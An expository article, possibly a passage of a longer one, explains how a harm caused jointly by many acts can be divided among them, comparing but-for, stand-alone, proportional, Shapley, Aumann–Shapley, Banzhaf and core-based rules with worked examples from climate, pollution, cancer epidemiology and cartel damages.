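# Apportioning a jointly caused harm among many contributing acts

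## How one harm can have many contributors, and why their separate effects may not add up

Apportioning a jointly caused harm means determining how much of it to attribute to each contributing act. Courts face this problem when several defendants injured one person, and epidemiologists face it when a patient had two dangerous exposures. Economists face the same problem with gains when they divide a profit among those who earned it.

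Climate change is the largest case. Greenhouse gases from a vast number of sources mix in one atmosphere, so nobody can tell from observing a hot day whose gases heated it. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, removed one fossil fuel company's emissions at a time from a climate model and found that Chevron accounts for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming in 2020. A similar problem arises when people delegate decisions or tasks to AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many incremental delegations could together weaken human control over economies, states and culture, which raises the question of how much of that loss a single delegation would account for.

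Figures like Chevron's, calculated for every emitter, may not add up to the total warming. Whether they do depends on how the acts combine. Often the acts don't combine by simple addition, and then different ways of measuring a contribution give different answers, sometimes very different ones.

### The harm function and three measures

N is the set of all the acts that contributed. The harm function, v(S), is the harm that would occur if only the acts in the set S took place. So v(N) is the harm that actually happened, and v(∅), with none of the acts, is the harm that would have happened anyway. (In the made-up examples below, v(∅) is zero.) Three acts give eight possible sets, ten give about a thousand, and thirty give about a billion. Usually only v(N) can be observed, and someone has to estimate the rest. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), Moehle, Boyd and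 Ang want to know which features of an investment strategy earned its return. They fill in the missing values with a simulator that reruns the strategy with some features switched off, and they point out that the attribution can only be as accurate as the simulator.

Taking an act out of the calculation also requires an assumption, called the baseline, about what would have happened in its place. When Callahan and Mankin subtract a company's carbon dioxide and methane from the world's emissions, they hold other things constant, including the global oil trade. This means that nobody else sells the oil instead. Someone who assumed that rival producers would have replaced all of that oil would get a contribution of zero from the same climate model. Climate physics can't settle which baseline is right, because the two rest on different claims about the oil market, and perhaps on different views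 of what a company should answer for.

Given a harm function and a baseline, the most familiar measure is the but-for contribution, which is the total harm minus the harm that would occur without act i, or v(N) − v(N without i). The name comes from the legal test of whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Climate researchers call the calculation "leave-one-out", and Chevron's 0.025 °C is an example.

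The stand-alone contribution of an act is the harm it would cause if no other contributor acted, v({i}) − v(∅). Some studies call this "leave-one-in". Both measures need only one counterfactual per act, which is a large part of their appeal when each counterfactual requires a simulation.

Proportional apportionment gives each contributor the same share of the harm as its share of some measured input, such as tonnes emitted. An emitter of 2% of the tonnes gets 2% of the damage. The calculation is simple and doesn't require estimating what would have happened without the individual act, but it does require an input that all the contributors have in common. Tonnes of carbon dioxide work for two power stations, but there is no obvious unit for adding a smoking habit to years of asbestos exposure at work.

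Shares assigned in proportion to a common input add up to the total harm by construction. A rule is complete if its shares always add up to the total. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Moehle and colleagues call it full attribution. But-for and stand-alone contributions may not add up to the total.

### Difference, share and blame

People who ask how much of a harm to attribute to someone may want to know several different things. An official deciding which power station to close wants to know what difference each station makes. A court dividing a fixed bill wants shares that sum to the bill. A newspaper reader who asks how much of a disaster was the engineer's fault may only want to know how badly the engineer behaved.

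Blame differs from the other two because it depends on the actor's state of mind. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes a firing squad of ten marksmen who kill a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. Any sensible division of the death would attribute all of it to the marksman with the live bullets, yet he knew no more than the other nine. Chockler and Halpern propose defining an actor's degree of blame as the responsibility the actor should have expected to bear, which gives each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10. In their other example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor is fully responsible in the causal sense but perhaps not to blame at all, although they add that what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor knew. They acknowledge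 that their definitions leave out much of ordinary moral judgement, including the actor's intentions and the alternatives that were available.

Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Two people who each fire a fatal shot at the same moment may both be wholly to blame for one death. The calculations that follow cover only differences and shares, not blame.

### When the measures agree

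Effects are additive when the harm of any set of acts equals the sum of the harms each would cause alone. Suppose three factories do damage of 6, 12 and 18 to separate stretches of a river, for a total of 36. Closing the third factory would reduce the damage by 18, which is also the damage it would do if it ran alone. When effects are additive, every act's but-for contribution equals its stand-alone contribution, and these contributions sum to the total. Proportional shares also match them if a unit of the measured input does the same harm whoever supplies it.

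Moehle and colleagues call the case where separate effects add up trivial, and give as an example a company whose profit is the sum of the profits of independent divisions. Without independence, the amount an act adds depends on which other acts are already present, and even its sign can change. In one of their illustrations, a strategy returns 5 with neither of two features, 12 with only the first, 8 with only the second, and 11 with both. The second feature therefore has no single effect, since it raises the return by 3 when added alone and lowers it by 1 when added to the first.

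### Rising effects

If harm equals the square of the total number of units, and three contributors supply 1, 2 and 3 units, the total harm is 6², or 36. Without the first contributor it would be 25, without the second 16 and without the third 9, so the but-for contributions are 11, 20 and 27, which sum to 58. The stand-alone contributions are 1, 4 and 9, which sum to 14.

Multiplying out the square shows where the gap comes from:

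(1 + 2 + 3)² = 1 + 4 + 9 + 2(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) = 14 + 22

The contributors would have caused 14 of the harm by acting separately. The other 22 exists only because they acted together, and each part of it depends on a pair of contributors. The stand-alone contributions add up to 14, which leaves out the 22 entirely. The but-for contributions add up to 14 + 22 + 22 = 58, because removing either member of a pair eliminates the harm that depends on both, so that harm is counted once for each member. Whenever each unit does more harm the more units there already are, the but-for sum exceeds the total and the stand-alone sum falls short of it.

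The separate effects of smoking and asbestos on lung cancer risk do not add up to their joint effect. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from a 1986 study that put the risk at 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone, and 4.51% for both. Together, the two exposures add 4.39 percentage points. For people with both, removing smoking lowers the risk by 3.84 points and removing asbestos lowers it by 3.56. These but-for reductions sum to 7.40 points, far more than the 4.39 that the exposures add together. On their own, smoking adds 0.83 points and asbestos adds 0.55, for a sum of only 1.38. The remaining 3.01 points appear only in people with both exposures, and the but-for figures include them twice.

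For a worker who had both exposures and developed the disease, Luo and colleagues propose splitting responsibility equally between the exposures if both played an active part. This includes workers whose cancer needed both exposures and workers for whom either would have been enough. The four risks are not enough to determine how many workers belong to each group, but the unknown number cancels out under the equal split, assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that no hidden factor distorts the comparison. This method assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to the background risk. Luo and colleagues chose the equal split in advance as a rule of fairness, and it could not have been derived from the cancer data.

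Harm can also be double counted when the contributors' shares sum to less than 100%. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, divide oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan into 19.7% due to smoking only, 18.5% due to chewing betel quid only, 27.1% due to the interaction of the two, and 34.7% due to neither. If the men gave up betel quid, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because those due to the interaction would also be prevented. If they instead gave up smoking, deaths would fall by 46.8%. These two figures sum to 92.4%, although the two habits together account for only 65.3% of the deaths, because the interaction is counted twice. With more risk factors, the sum can exceed 100%. Lee and Wu cite estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide accounting of illness and its causes, in which the fractions of oesophageal cancer deaths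 due to five risk factors sum to 115.8%.

Lee and Wu's remedy is to report the interactions as separate items. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) distinguishes decomposition, which identifies every interaction among the factors, from attribution, which must end with one number for each factor. Lee and Wu's method is a decomposition. It avoids double counting, but it assigns the 27.1% to smoking and betel quid jointly, without determining how much of it to attribute to each.

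### Diminishing effects

If harm equals the square root of the number of acts, 100 identical acts cause a total harm of 10. With one act fewer, the harm would be the square root of 99, or about 9.95, so each act's but-for contribution is about 0.05. These contributions sum to about 5, which seems to leave half the harm unattributed to any act. Each act alone would have caused a harm of 1, so the stand-alone contributions sum to 100, ten times the actual harm.

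The errors here are the reverse of those in the squared example. But-for contributions add up to less than the total harm, because they measure each act as though it came last, when the other 99 have already done most of the damage. Stand-alone contributions add up to more than the total, because they measure each act as though it came first, on an untouched surface. Only one act can actually come first or last. Methane is a real example, since each additional tonne warms the planet slightly less than the one before.

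Air pollution in India shows how large the gap can be. Conibear, Butt and colleagues (2018), in *Residential energy use emissions dominate health impacts*, simulated a year of fine-particle pollution over the country with all its sources, then repeated the simulation seven times with a different sector switched off each time. They estimated that this pollution causes 990,000 premature deaths a year. The deaths avoided by removing each sector alone add up to only 469,000, or 47% of the total. When they instead assigned each sector a share of the deaths in proportion to its share of the pollution, the sum was 1,012,000.

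The figure is low because the curve relating exposure to death is steep in fairly clean air and flattens out where the air is very dirty, so removing one of several heavy sources from a dirty city saves relatively few lives. Household fuel burning has a proportional share of 511,000 deaths, but removing it would avert only 256,000. Conibear and colleagues rightly say that the two methods "answer different questions". A promise to save 511,000 lives by cleaning up household stoves alone would be double what the model supports. It would also be wrong to report that all seven sectors together kill 469,000 people, since that omits more than half of the deaths. The uncertainty in the estimates is large (the range for the total is 660,000 to 1,350,000), but it does not explain the gap, because both sets of figures come from the same simulations and the same curve.

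The proportional shares add up to 102% of the total instead of 100%, because Conibear and colleagues measured each sector's contribution to the pollution by leaving that sector out, and pollution is not perfectly additive. The seven resulting reductions sum to about 58.5 micrograms per cubic metre, while the simulated average is 57.2. Proportional shares add up to 100% only if the measured contributions add up to the total.

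A flattening curve also makes it risky to scale up from small changes. *Source Attribution of PM2.5 Health Benefits Over Northern Hemisphere* estimates the deaths that a 10% cut in emissions would prevent at present pollution levels, where the curve is flattest. Multiplying that number by ten would probably greatly understate the benefit of eliminating the emissions, so the study reports results only for the 10% cut.

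### Thresholds

Some harms happen all at once when the number of acts reaches a minimum. Suppose a harm of 100 occurs if at least six people act, and exactly six do. If any one of them had not acted, the harm would not have occurred. Each person's but-for contribution is therefore 100, and the six contributions sum to 600.

Suppose instead that ten people act. Without any one of them, the other nine are still more than enough to cause the harm, so every but-for contribution is 0. This is called overdetermination, which means that more acts occur than the harm requires. Stand-alone contributions are also 0, whether six people act or ten, because one act alone falls short of the six required. Proportional shares give each person 16.7 when six people act and 10 when ten do.

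The harm is 100 in both cases, and the original six people acted the same way in each. Adding a seventh person is enough to reduce everyone's but-for contribution from the whole harm to none of it. The ten acts together still caused the harm, since removing any five of them would have prevented all of it. The but-for test misses this because it removes only one act at a time. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes both errors in teams of decision-makers. It defines an agent's marginal contribution as the improvement the team would see if that agent alone had acted better. According to the study, these scores can sum to more than the total possible improvement, and they can sum to very little when an improvement requires several agents to change together.

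Elections have the same structure. Chockler and Halpern compare a candidate who wins by 6 votes to 5 with one who wins by 11 to 0. Each winning vote was decisive in the close race but none was in the landslide, though it would be odd to say that nobody elected the second candidate. They therefore count the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Each winning voter's responsibility is 1 in the close race and 1/6 in the landslide, where five others would have to switch.

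With a threshold of six, their formula gives each person a degree of 1 when six act and 1/5 when ten do. This seems a clear improvement, because the degree declines gradually instead of jumping from everything to nothing. But the degrees sum to 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares, and a court would need a further step to divide a bill with them.

A threshold can also be as low as one. Moehle and colleagues consider two features, either of which is enough for a performance of 1, and having both still gives 1. The features' stand-alone contributions sum to 2, and their but-for contributions sum to 0.

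### Why rescaling is not enough

If the contributions sum to the wrong number, the obvious repair is to multiply them all by whatever factor makes the sum right. In the squared example the but-for contributions sum to 58 and the harm is 36, so each shrinks by the factor 36/58. The stand-alone contributions grow by 36/14. Both sets now sum to 36, as the proportional shares did from the start:

| Contributor | But-for, rescaled | Proportional | Stand-alone, rescaled |
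|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 6.8 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 2 units | 12.4 | 12 | 10.3 |
| 3 units | 16.8 | 18 | 23.1 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The shares in each column add up to the whole harm, but they differ between columns, so a correct total doesn't show which set of shares is right. The smallest contributor would pay more than two and a half times as much under one column as under another. The choice also matters with real figures. In the asbestos case, smoking's share of the extra cancer risk is 52% if one rescales the but-for contributions and 60% if one rescales the stand-alone ones.

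Rescaling also loses the meaning of the original numbers. Without the largest contributor, the harm would fall by 27, but the rescaled figure of 16.8 is not the effect of removing anything. Someone could defend 16.8 as a fair share, but they would have to explain why every contributor's figure should shrink by the same 38%. A uniform cut ignores how unevenly the excess is spread among the contributors. Harm done jointly with others makes up 10 of the smallest contributor's 11 and 18 of the largest contributor's 27.

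Rescaled but-for shares can also change when contributors merge. Suppose the contributors of 2 and 3 units merge into a single firm with 5. The smallest contributor's but-for contribution is still 11, and the merged firm's is 35. When these are rescaled to sum to 36, the smallest contributor's share rises from 6.8 to 8.6, although neither its own conduct nor the total harm has changed. Its proportional share stays at 6. Billing companies by rescaled but-for shares would therefore give them a reason to merge on paper.

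Multiplying the contributions so that they sum to the total harm doesn't work when the harm is overdetermined. If ten people act and a harm of 100 needs only six of them, every but-for contribution and every stand-alone contribution is zero, so no multiplier can make them sum to 100. Most people would say that each of the ten should get 10. That answer is sensible, but it relies on the principles that identical acts deserve identical shares and that the shares should add up to the whole harm. These are principles about how to divide the harm, not measurements of anyone's effect. The Shapley value, which averages the harm an act adds over every order in which the acts could be added, is based on principles of this kind.

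## The Shapley value and other rules derived from axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 in the theory of cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and divide what they win. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The same calculation works equally well for losses, so it can divide a harm among the acts that caused it.

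### Averaging over every order

Take the contributors of 1, 2 and 3 units again, with harm equal to the square of the total. Add them one at a time, starting from none, and record how much harm each adds when its turn comes. There are six possible orders:

| Order | 1 unit adds | 2 units add | 3 units add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
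| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Every row sums to 36, because in any order the additions take the harm from zero to its full amount. The averages therefore also sum to 36, which makes the Shapley value a complete rule. A contributor that comes first adds its stand-alone contribution, and one that comes last adds its but-for contribution, so the average includes both. The shares equal the proportional ones here, but this is peculiar to squared harm.

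For an act i among n acts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of acts in S. The second bracket is the harm that i adds to S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the acts in S, and no others, come before i. With three acts it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one act, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. The largest contributor's share is then 9/3 + 15/6 + 21/6 + 27/3 = 18.

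The six orders are imaginary, and the contributors may all have acted at once. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, use the Shapley value to divide what a price-fixing cartel owes its customers. They point out that weighting the orders equally treats the firms as alike in their moral choice to obey the law or not, however much their economic effects differ. Someone who wants a ringleader to pay more than a reluctant follower has to add that to the calculation.

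### Four axioms that leave only one rule

The weights in the formula may look arbitrary, but Shapley derived them from conditions that a rule should satisfy. The usual modern list has four:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total harm.
- Symmetry: if two acts add the same harm to every set that contains neither, they get equal shares.
- Null player: an act that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
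- Additivity: if someone divides two harms separately and adds up the results, each act's total is the same as if they had divided the two harms as one.

(Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, had three axioms, with the null player condition folded into efficiency.)

To see why only one rule satisfies all four, suppose that the contributors still supply 1, 2 and 3 units but harm is the cube of the total, 216. This harm is the sum of pieces, one for each set of acts. A set's piece is the harm that appears only when every act in the set is present. The pieces for single acts are 1, 8 and 27, the harms the contributors would cause separately. The contributors of 1 and 2 units together cause 27, which is 18 more than their separate harms, so the piece for that pair is 18. Similarly, the piece for 1 and 3 is 36, and the piece for 2 and 3 is 90. These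 six pieces sum to 180, and the remaining 36 is the piece for all three acts.

Now divide the piece of 90 as though it were a separate harm. The 1-unit contributor is a null player in it and gets nothing. The other two are interchangeable, since the piece vanishes without either of them, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares 45 each. The same reasoning settles every other piece. Additivity then requires each contributor's share of the whole harm to be the sum of its shares of the pieces:

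- 1 unit: 1 + 9 + 18 + 12 = 40
- 2 units: 8 + 9 + 45 + 12 = 74
- 3 units: 27 + 18 + 45 + 12 = 102

The four axioms determine the result at every step, so only one rule satisfies them all. The average over all orders also satisfies them, so it must be the same rule, and averaging the six orders does give 40, 74 and 102.

The Shapley value therefore splits each interaction equally among the acts that produce it. An interaction can be negative. If either of two acts is enough for a harm of 1, each act has a piece of 1 on its own and their interaction is −1, so each act gets 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. When Luo, Deng and colleagues divide lung cancer between smoking and asbestos, the percentages they assign are also the Shapley values of the two exposures.

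The equal split is a normative choice despite the proof, because measurements can establish that the interaction is 90 but not how to divide it. Symmetry treats the contributors of 2 and 3 units as interchangeable within the piece of 90, even though one supplied 50% more than the other. The fact that neither could have produced any of the 90 without the other doesn't favor an equal split over one in the ratio 2 to 3.

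The proof also needs the axioms to hold over a wide enough range of harms. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, a 2008 paper giving a new proof, notes that Shapley's axioms fail to pick out a single rule on the class of strictly monotone games, in which every act always adds something. Such games have no null players (acts that add nothing), so the null player axiom excludes nothing, and dividing the total equally satisfies the other three axioms. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, so someone who invokes Shapley's theorem there also has to commit to how the rule would treat an imaginary emitter that added nothing.

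### Doing without additivity

Additivity is attractive when the harms are separate. Napel and Welter give the example of a cartel that overcharged customers in several markets. A firm should owe the same total whether its share is calculated market by market or all at once. But additivity also excludes some aims that a reasonable person could have, such as limiting any one contributor's burden to half of the total, because whether that limit applies depends on all the harms together.

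Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the Shapley value without the linearity axiom. In this working paper and the better-known 1985 article that followed, he kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under this condition, an act's share must not fall if the harm it adds to every set rises or stays the same. Applying the condition in both directions implies that an act's share can depend only on the harm it adds to each set.

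Rescaled but-for contributions fail this test. Suppose, in the squared-harm example, that the contributors of 2 and 3 units also do an extra harm of 10 whenever they act together. The smallest contributor still adds exactly what it added before, whichever others are present. Yet its rescaled but-for share falls from 6.8 to 6.5, because the others' contributions grow and the common multiplier changes. Equal division also fails, because it raises the smallest contributor's share from 12 to 15.3. The smallest contributor's Shapley share stays at 6, and the other two split the extra 10.

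The proof again uses the pieces. If there are none, every act's share is zero. Otherwise, take an act that is missing from at least one piece. Deleting that piece leaves everything the act adds unchanged, so its share must be the same as in the harm with one piece fewer. Repeating the argument for harms with fewer and fewer pieces shows that this share is the Shapley value. The remaining acts belong to every piece, so they are interchangeable and get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the amount. (Young's own version starts from a symmetric game and subtracts pieces from it.) In the survey *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) finds it surprising that additivity follows from axioms that don't include it.

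Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, prefer Young's axioms to Shapley's for dividing damages. One of Young's axioms, strong monotonicity, also has a practical advantage. According to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), it deters players from deliberately underperforming to gain a larger payoff. Applied to harm, it means that a contributor who reduces the harm it adds to every set of other contributors can't end up owing more.

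Someone who thinks that partners in a venture should carry each other's losses will still reject the idea that a share depends only on the partner's own effects. Game theorists have rules for this view too. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) deals with the egalitarian Shapley values, which mix the Shapley value with equal division. A half-and-half mixture would divide the cubed harm into 56, 73 and 87. It would also assign part of the harm to an act that had no effect, which is harder to defend for a harm than for a profit.

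Hart describes another way to reach the Shapley value, which he found with Andreu Mas-Colell. It starts from the but-for contribution, but replaces the harm of each set of acts with a different number, called its potential. The potentials are chosen so that the differences made by removing one act at a time from a set sum to that set's harm. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that only one choice of potentials works. For the cubed harm, the potential of all three acts is 120. It is 80 without the smallest contributor, 46 without the middle one and 18 without the largest. The differences, 40, 74 and 102, are the Shapley values.

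This calculation uses only the harm in question and the smaller sets of acts within it, so it requires no comparison with unrelated harms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, similarly proved that Shapley's original axioms determine the value even when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game at hand. This result weakens the objection that additivity relies on far-fetched comparisons, though anyone who wants to cap the largest bill still has reason to reject additivity.

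### Acts that differ, and acts that don't

If all the acts are interchangeable, symmetry makes their shares equal and efficiency fixes the total, so the other axioms aren't needed to determine the shares. When ten people act and six are enough for a harm of 100, the Shapley value gives each of them 10, as does every other rule that satisfies these two axioms. The same is true of the 100 identical acts whose harm was the square root of their number, which get 0.1 each. Computing Shapley values for identical acts and concluding that they bear equal responsibility therefore only restates the symmetry assumption.

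Napel and Welter rewrite the formula to show this. Each act starts with an equal share, v(N)/n. For each set size below n, they take the average harm of the sets that include the act and subtract the average harm of the sets that leave it out. They add up these differences, divide by n, and add the result to the equal share as a correction. For the smallest contributor to the cubed harm, the equal share is 72. This contributor alone does 16.5 less harm than the other two do alone on average, and sets of two do 79.5 less harm on average when they include it. The correction is −96/3 = −32, which leaves 40. When the acts are identical, every correction is zero.

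Whether firms are interchangeable depends on their effects on the harm rather than their sizes. In Napel and Welter's example, three firms fix prices, and firms 1 and 2 make products that are close substitutes. The cartel raises the price of firm 1's product by 37.49 per unit. According to their market model, firms 1 and 2 could have raised it by 28.20 without firm 3, while firms 1 and 3 could have raised it by only 1.67 and firms 2 and 3 by only 0.73. No firm could have raised it alone. The Shapley shares of this overcharge are 46.0% for firm 1, 44.7% for firm 2 and 9.3% for firm 3. Firm 3 sold 47.0% of the cartel's goods, so a division by sales would charge it five times as much, although it affected this overcharge much less than the other two firms did. The Shapley value adds information here because it uses differences between the firms that their sales figures don't capture.

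The Shapley value can only use the differences that someone puts into v(S), though, and the axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Napel and Welter assume that a firm outside the cartel would have competed for its own profit while the remaining members carried on colluding. They add that a more careful analysis might ask whether a smaller cartel would have held together, and set its damage to zero if not. Suppose that any refusal would have broken up the whole cartel. Then every smaller set does no harm, and each firm gets a third because all three are equally necessary. Firm 3's share rises from 9.3% to 33.3% with the same prices and formula.

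### One act or several

The cubed example also shows another weakness of the Shapley value, which is that shares can depend on how conduct is divided into acts. Suppose the contributor of 3 units is a company whose conduct is recorded as three acts of 1 unit each. The harm is still 216, but there are now five acts, one of 2 units and four of 1 unit. The act of 2 units gets 68 and the others get 37 each, so the company's total share rises from 102 to 111. The other two contributors' shares fall from 74 to 68 and from 40 to 37, although nobody has done anything differently.

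This happens because each interaction is split equally among the acts involved in it. When the company counts as one act, it takes half of its interaction with the 2-unit contributor. When it counts as three, part of that interaction involves two of the company's acts and the 2-unit contributor, so the company takes two thirds of that part. Dividing the company's conduct into more and more acts, while the others stay whole, would push its share towards 115.5.

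A consistent answer is to split every contributor, so that all six units count as separate acts. The units are identical, so each gets 36, and the contributors get 36, 72 and 108. These are the Aumann–Shapley shares, named after Robert Aumann and Shapley, whose *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) studied games with so many players that no single one matters. Hart explains that a player's value in such a game is usually the average of what the player adds to coalitions that are perfect samples of the whole population.

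For a divisible input, this means letting all contributions grow from zero to their actual size in fixed proportions, and charging each unit the average marginal harm along the way. If F is the harm as a function of the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, contributor i's share is

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(t·x) dt

where t runs from nothing to the full contributions. For cubed harm, one more unit adds harm at a rate of three times the square of the total so far. With a final total of 6, that rate averages 36 along the path, so each unit pays 36. Recording one unit as two half-units changes nothing.

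When harm depends only on a total, as it does here, the Aumann–Shapley shares are always the proportional shares. The two can differ when the inputs affect the harm in different ways. Suppose one contributor supplies an amount a, another an amount b, and the harm is a × b². The Aumann–Shapley rule gives the first contributor one third of the harm and the second two thirds, whatever units they measure their inputs in. The ordinary Shapley value gives them half each, since neither does any harm alone. The results differ because the Shapley value removes a contributor entirely, while the Aumann–Shapley rule removes a small amount of the contributor's input at a time.

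So the choice between them depends partly on whether a contribution can be divided. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be, but it is harder to say what half of a signature on a contract would be, or half of a decision to hand an office's work to an AI system. Often there is also no natural way to count the acts. A company's emissions could be one act, or one for each year, or one for each power station. An organisation's adoption of AI could be a single delegation or one for each task. Someone who applies the ordinary Shapley value in these cases has to justify how they counted the acts as well as their choice of formula.

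### A threshold with unequal acts

Four factories discharge waste into a lake, one of them 3 units and the others 1 unit each. The fish die if the total reaches 4 units, and their loss counts as a harm of 1. The factories are added one at a time in some order, and the whole harm falls to the one that first brings the total to 4 or more. The small factories can't reach 4 without the large one, so the harm falls to the large factory whenever at least one small factory comes before it. This happens in 3/4 of the orders, so its share is 3/4. The harm falls to a small factory only if the large one comes first and that small factory comes second. This happens in 1/12 of the orders, so each small factory's share is 1/12.

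The other measures divide the harm quite differently. Proportional shares are 1/2 for the large factory and 1/6 for each small one. The but-for contributions are 1, 0, 0 and 0, because the fish would live without the large factory but would still die if any one small factory were removed. These contributions sum to the total harm, but they assign no share to the small factories, even though the large one alone could not have killed the fish. The Shapley shares seem more sensible, because they reflect that the large factory needed help and that any of the small ones could have provided it.

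Splitting lowers a contributor's share here, whereas with cubed harm it raised it. If the large factory's discharge counts as three separate acts, there are six identical acts, and the three parts together get 1/2, down from 3/4. If the small factories merge instead, there are two factories of 3 units each, both are necessary for the harm, and the merged firm gets 1/2, up from a combined 1/4. So there is no general correction for firms that divide themselves on paper.

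### Weighted values, the Banzhaf index and the core

A weighted Shapley value drops symmetry by giving each contributor a weight and dividing each interaction among its contributors in proportion to their weights instead of equally. Ferey and Dehez suggest that a judge could use weights to reflect negligence. Weights could also reflect size. If the contributors to the cubed harm have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the shares become 22, 68 and 126. The smallest contributor's share falls from slightly above its proportional share of 36 to well below it, because it still bears only 1 for the harm it would have done alone and now bears less of every interaction.

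The Banzhaf index satisfies symmetry but not completeness. It is named after J. F. Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in the *Rutgers Law Review* in 1965. The index averages the harm an act adds over all sets of the other acts, weighting each set equally, rather than over orders. The smallest contributor to the cubed harm adds 1 to the empty set, 19 to the 2-unit contributor, 37 to the 3-unit contributor and 91 to both, an average of 37.

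| Rule, for cubed harm | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 91 | 152 | 189 | 432 |
| Stand-alone | 1 | 8 | 27 | 36 |
| Aumann–Shapley (proportional) | 36 | 72 | 108 | 216 |
| Shapley | 40 | 74 | 102 | 216 |
| Shapley, weighted by size | 22 | 68 | 126 | 216 |
| Banzhaf | 37 | 71 | 99 | 207 |

The Banzhaf figures fall short by 9 because each act gets only a quarter of an interaction among three acts, which leaves the last quarter of the 36 unassigned. If a harm needs ten acts and exactly ten occur, each has an index of 1/512, and together they account for only about 2% of the harm. In the lake example the total is too high, at 1.25, because the index is 7/8 for the large factory and 1/8 for each small one. The index measures how often an act would be decisive if each of the others were as likely to happen as not, so the indices need not add up to the whole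 harm.

The core is a set of limits on any division, which Ferey and Dehez state for damages. Every group of contributors should pay at least the harm it would have caused without the others, and at most the harm its participation added. If the payments sum to the total harm, each of these conditions implies the other.

For the cubed harm, the limits exclude very little. The smallest contributor can pay anything from 1 to 91, and all the complete rules in the table satisfy the limits, as does an equal split of 72 each. In the lake, the limits allow only the division in which the large factory pays the whole bill. The large factory and any one small factory could together have killed the fish, so each such pair must pay the full amount, which is possible only if the large factory pays all of it. The Shapley value is outside the core here. If either of two acts would have been enough to cause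 the harm, each would have to pay for all of it, so the core is empty. Napel and Welter note that the core can also be empty for cartels when a large part of the cartel could have done nearly all of the damage.

The core is most useful when harms build on one another. Suppose one act does a harm of 60, a second adds 30 that depends on the first, and a third adds 30 that depends on both. The Shapley value assigns them 85, 25 and 10, since the first act's share also includes half of the second harm and a third of the last. In the core, the first act's share is at least 60 and the third's is at most 30. For sequential harms like these, Ferey and Dehez show that the divisions in the core are exactly those that some choice of weights would produce. The sequence of harms determines which divisions are in the core, but choosing among them requires a judgement about the people involved.

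### Calculation and sampling

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires knowing the harm caused by every set of acts, and the number of sets doubles with each additional act. *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) considers a joint project with too many participants for anyone to work out the cost of every combination, and extends the Shapley value to games in which some values of v(S) are unknown. Identical acts reduce the work further, because only the number of acts in a set matters, so a million acts may need no more than a million and one values.

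Otherwise, the usual solution is to sample orders at random, record how much harm each act adds in each order, and average the results for each act. If the harm function is exact, the amounts added in each sampled order sum to the total harm, so the estimated shares do too. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) uses this method to divide the risk of stroke among ten risk factors. It samples 10,000 of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.20 percentage points. For ten factors, sampling saves less computation than this suggests, because there are only 1,024 sets to evaluate, while 10,000 orders of ten steps involve up to 100,000 evaluations. The repeated evaluations do help to average out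 random error in the simulation used to calculate the harm. With thirty acts, 10,000 orders would need at most 300,000 evaluations, compared with about a billion to evaluate every set.

Sampling works badly for very small contributors. A standard error of 0.2 percentage points matters little for high blood pressure, which accounts for an estimated 23.0% of strokes. For alcohol, at 1.4%, the standard error of 0.16 percentage points is more than a tenth of the estimate. The share of an act responsible for a millionth of a harm would be far smaller than errors of this size. It would have to come from a formula, such as the Aumann–Shapley integral, or from the assumption that the act is identical to many others.

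### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists arrived at the same average separately. Their population attributable fraction is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without a given risk factor. It is a but-for contribution and counts interactions more than once, which is why the fractions for oesophageal cancer added up to more than 100%.

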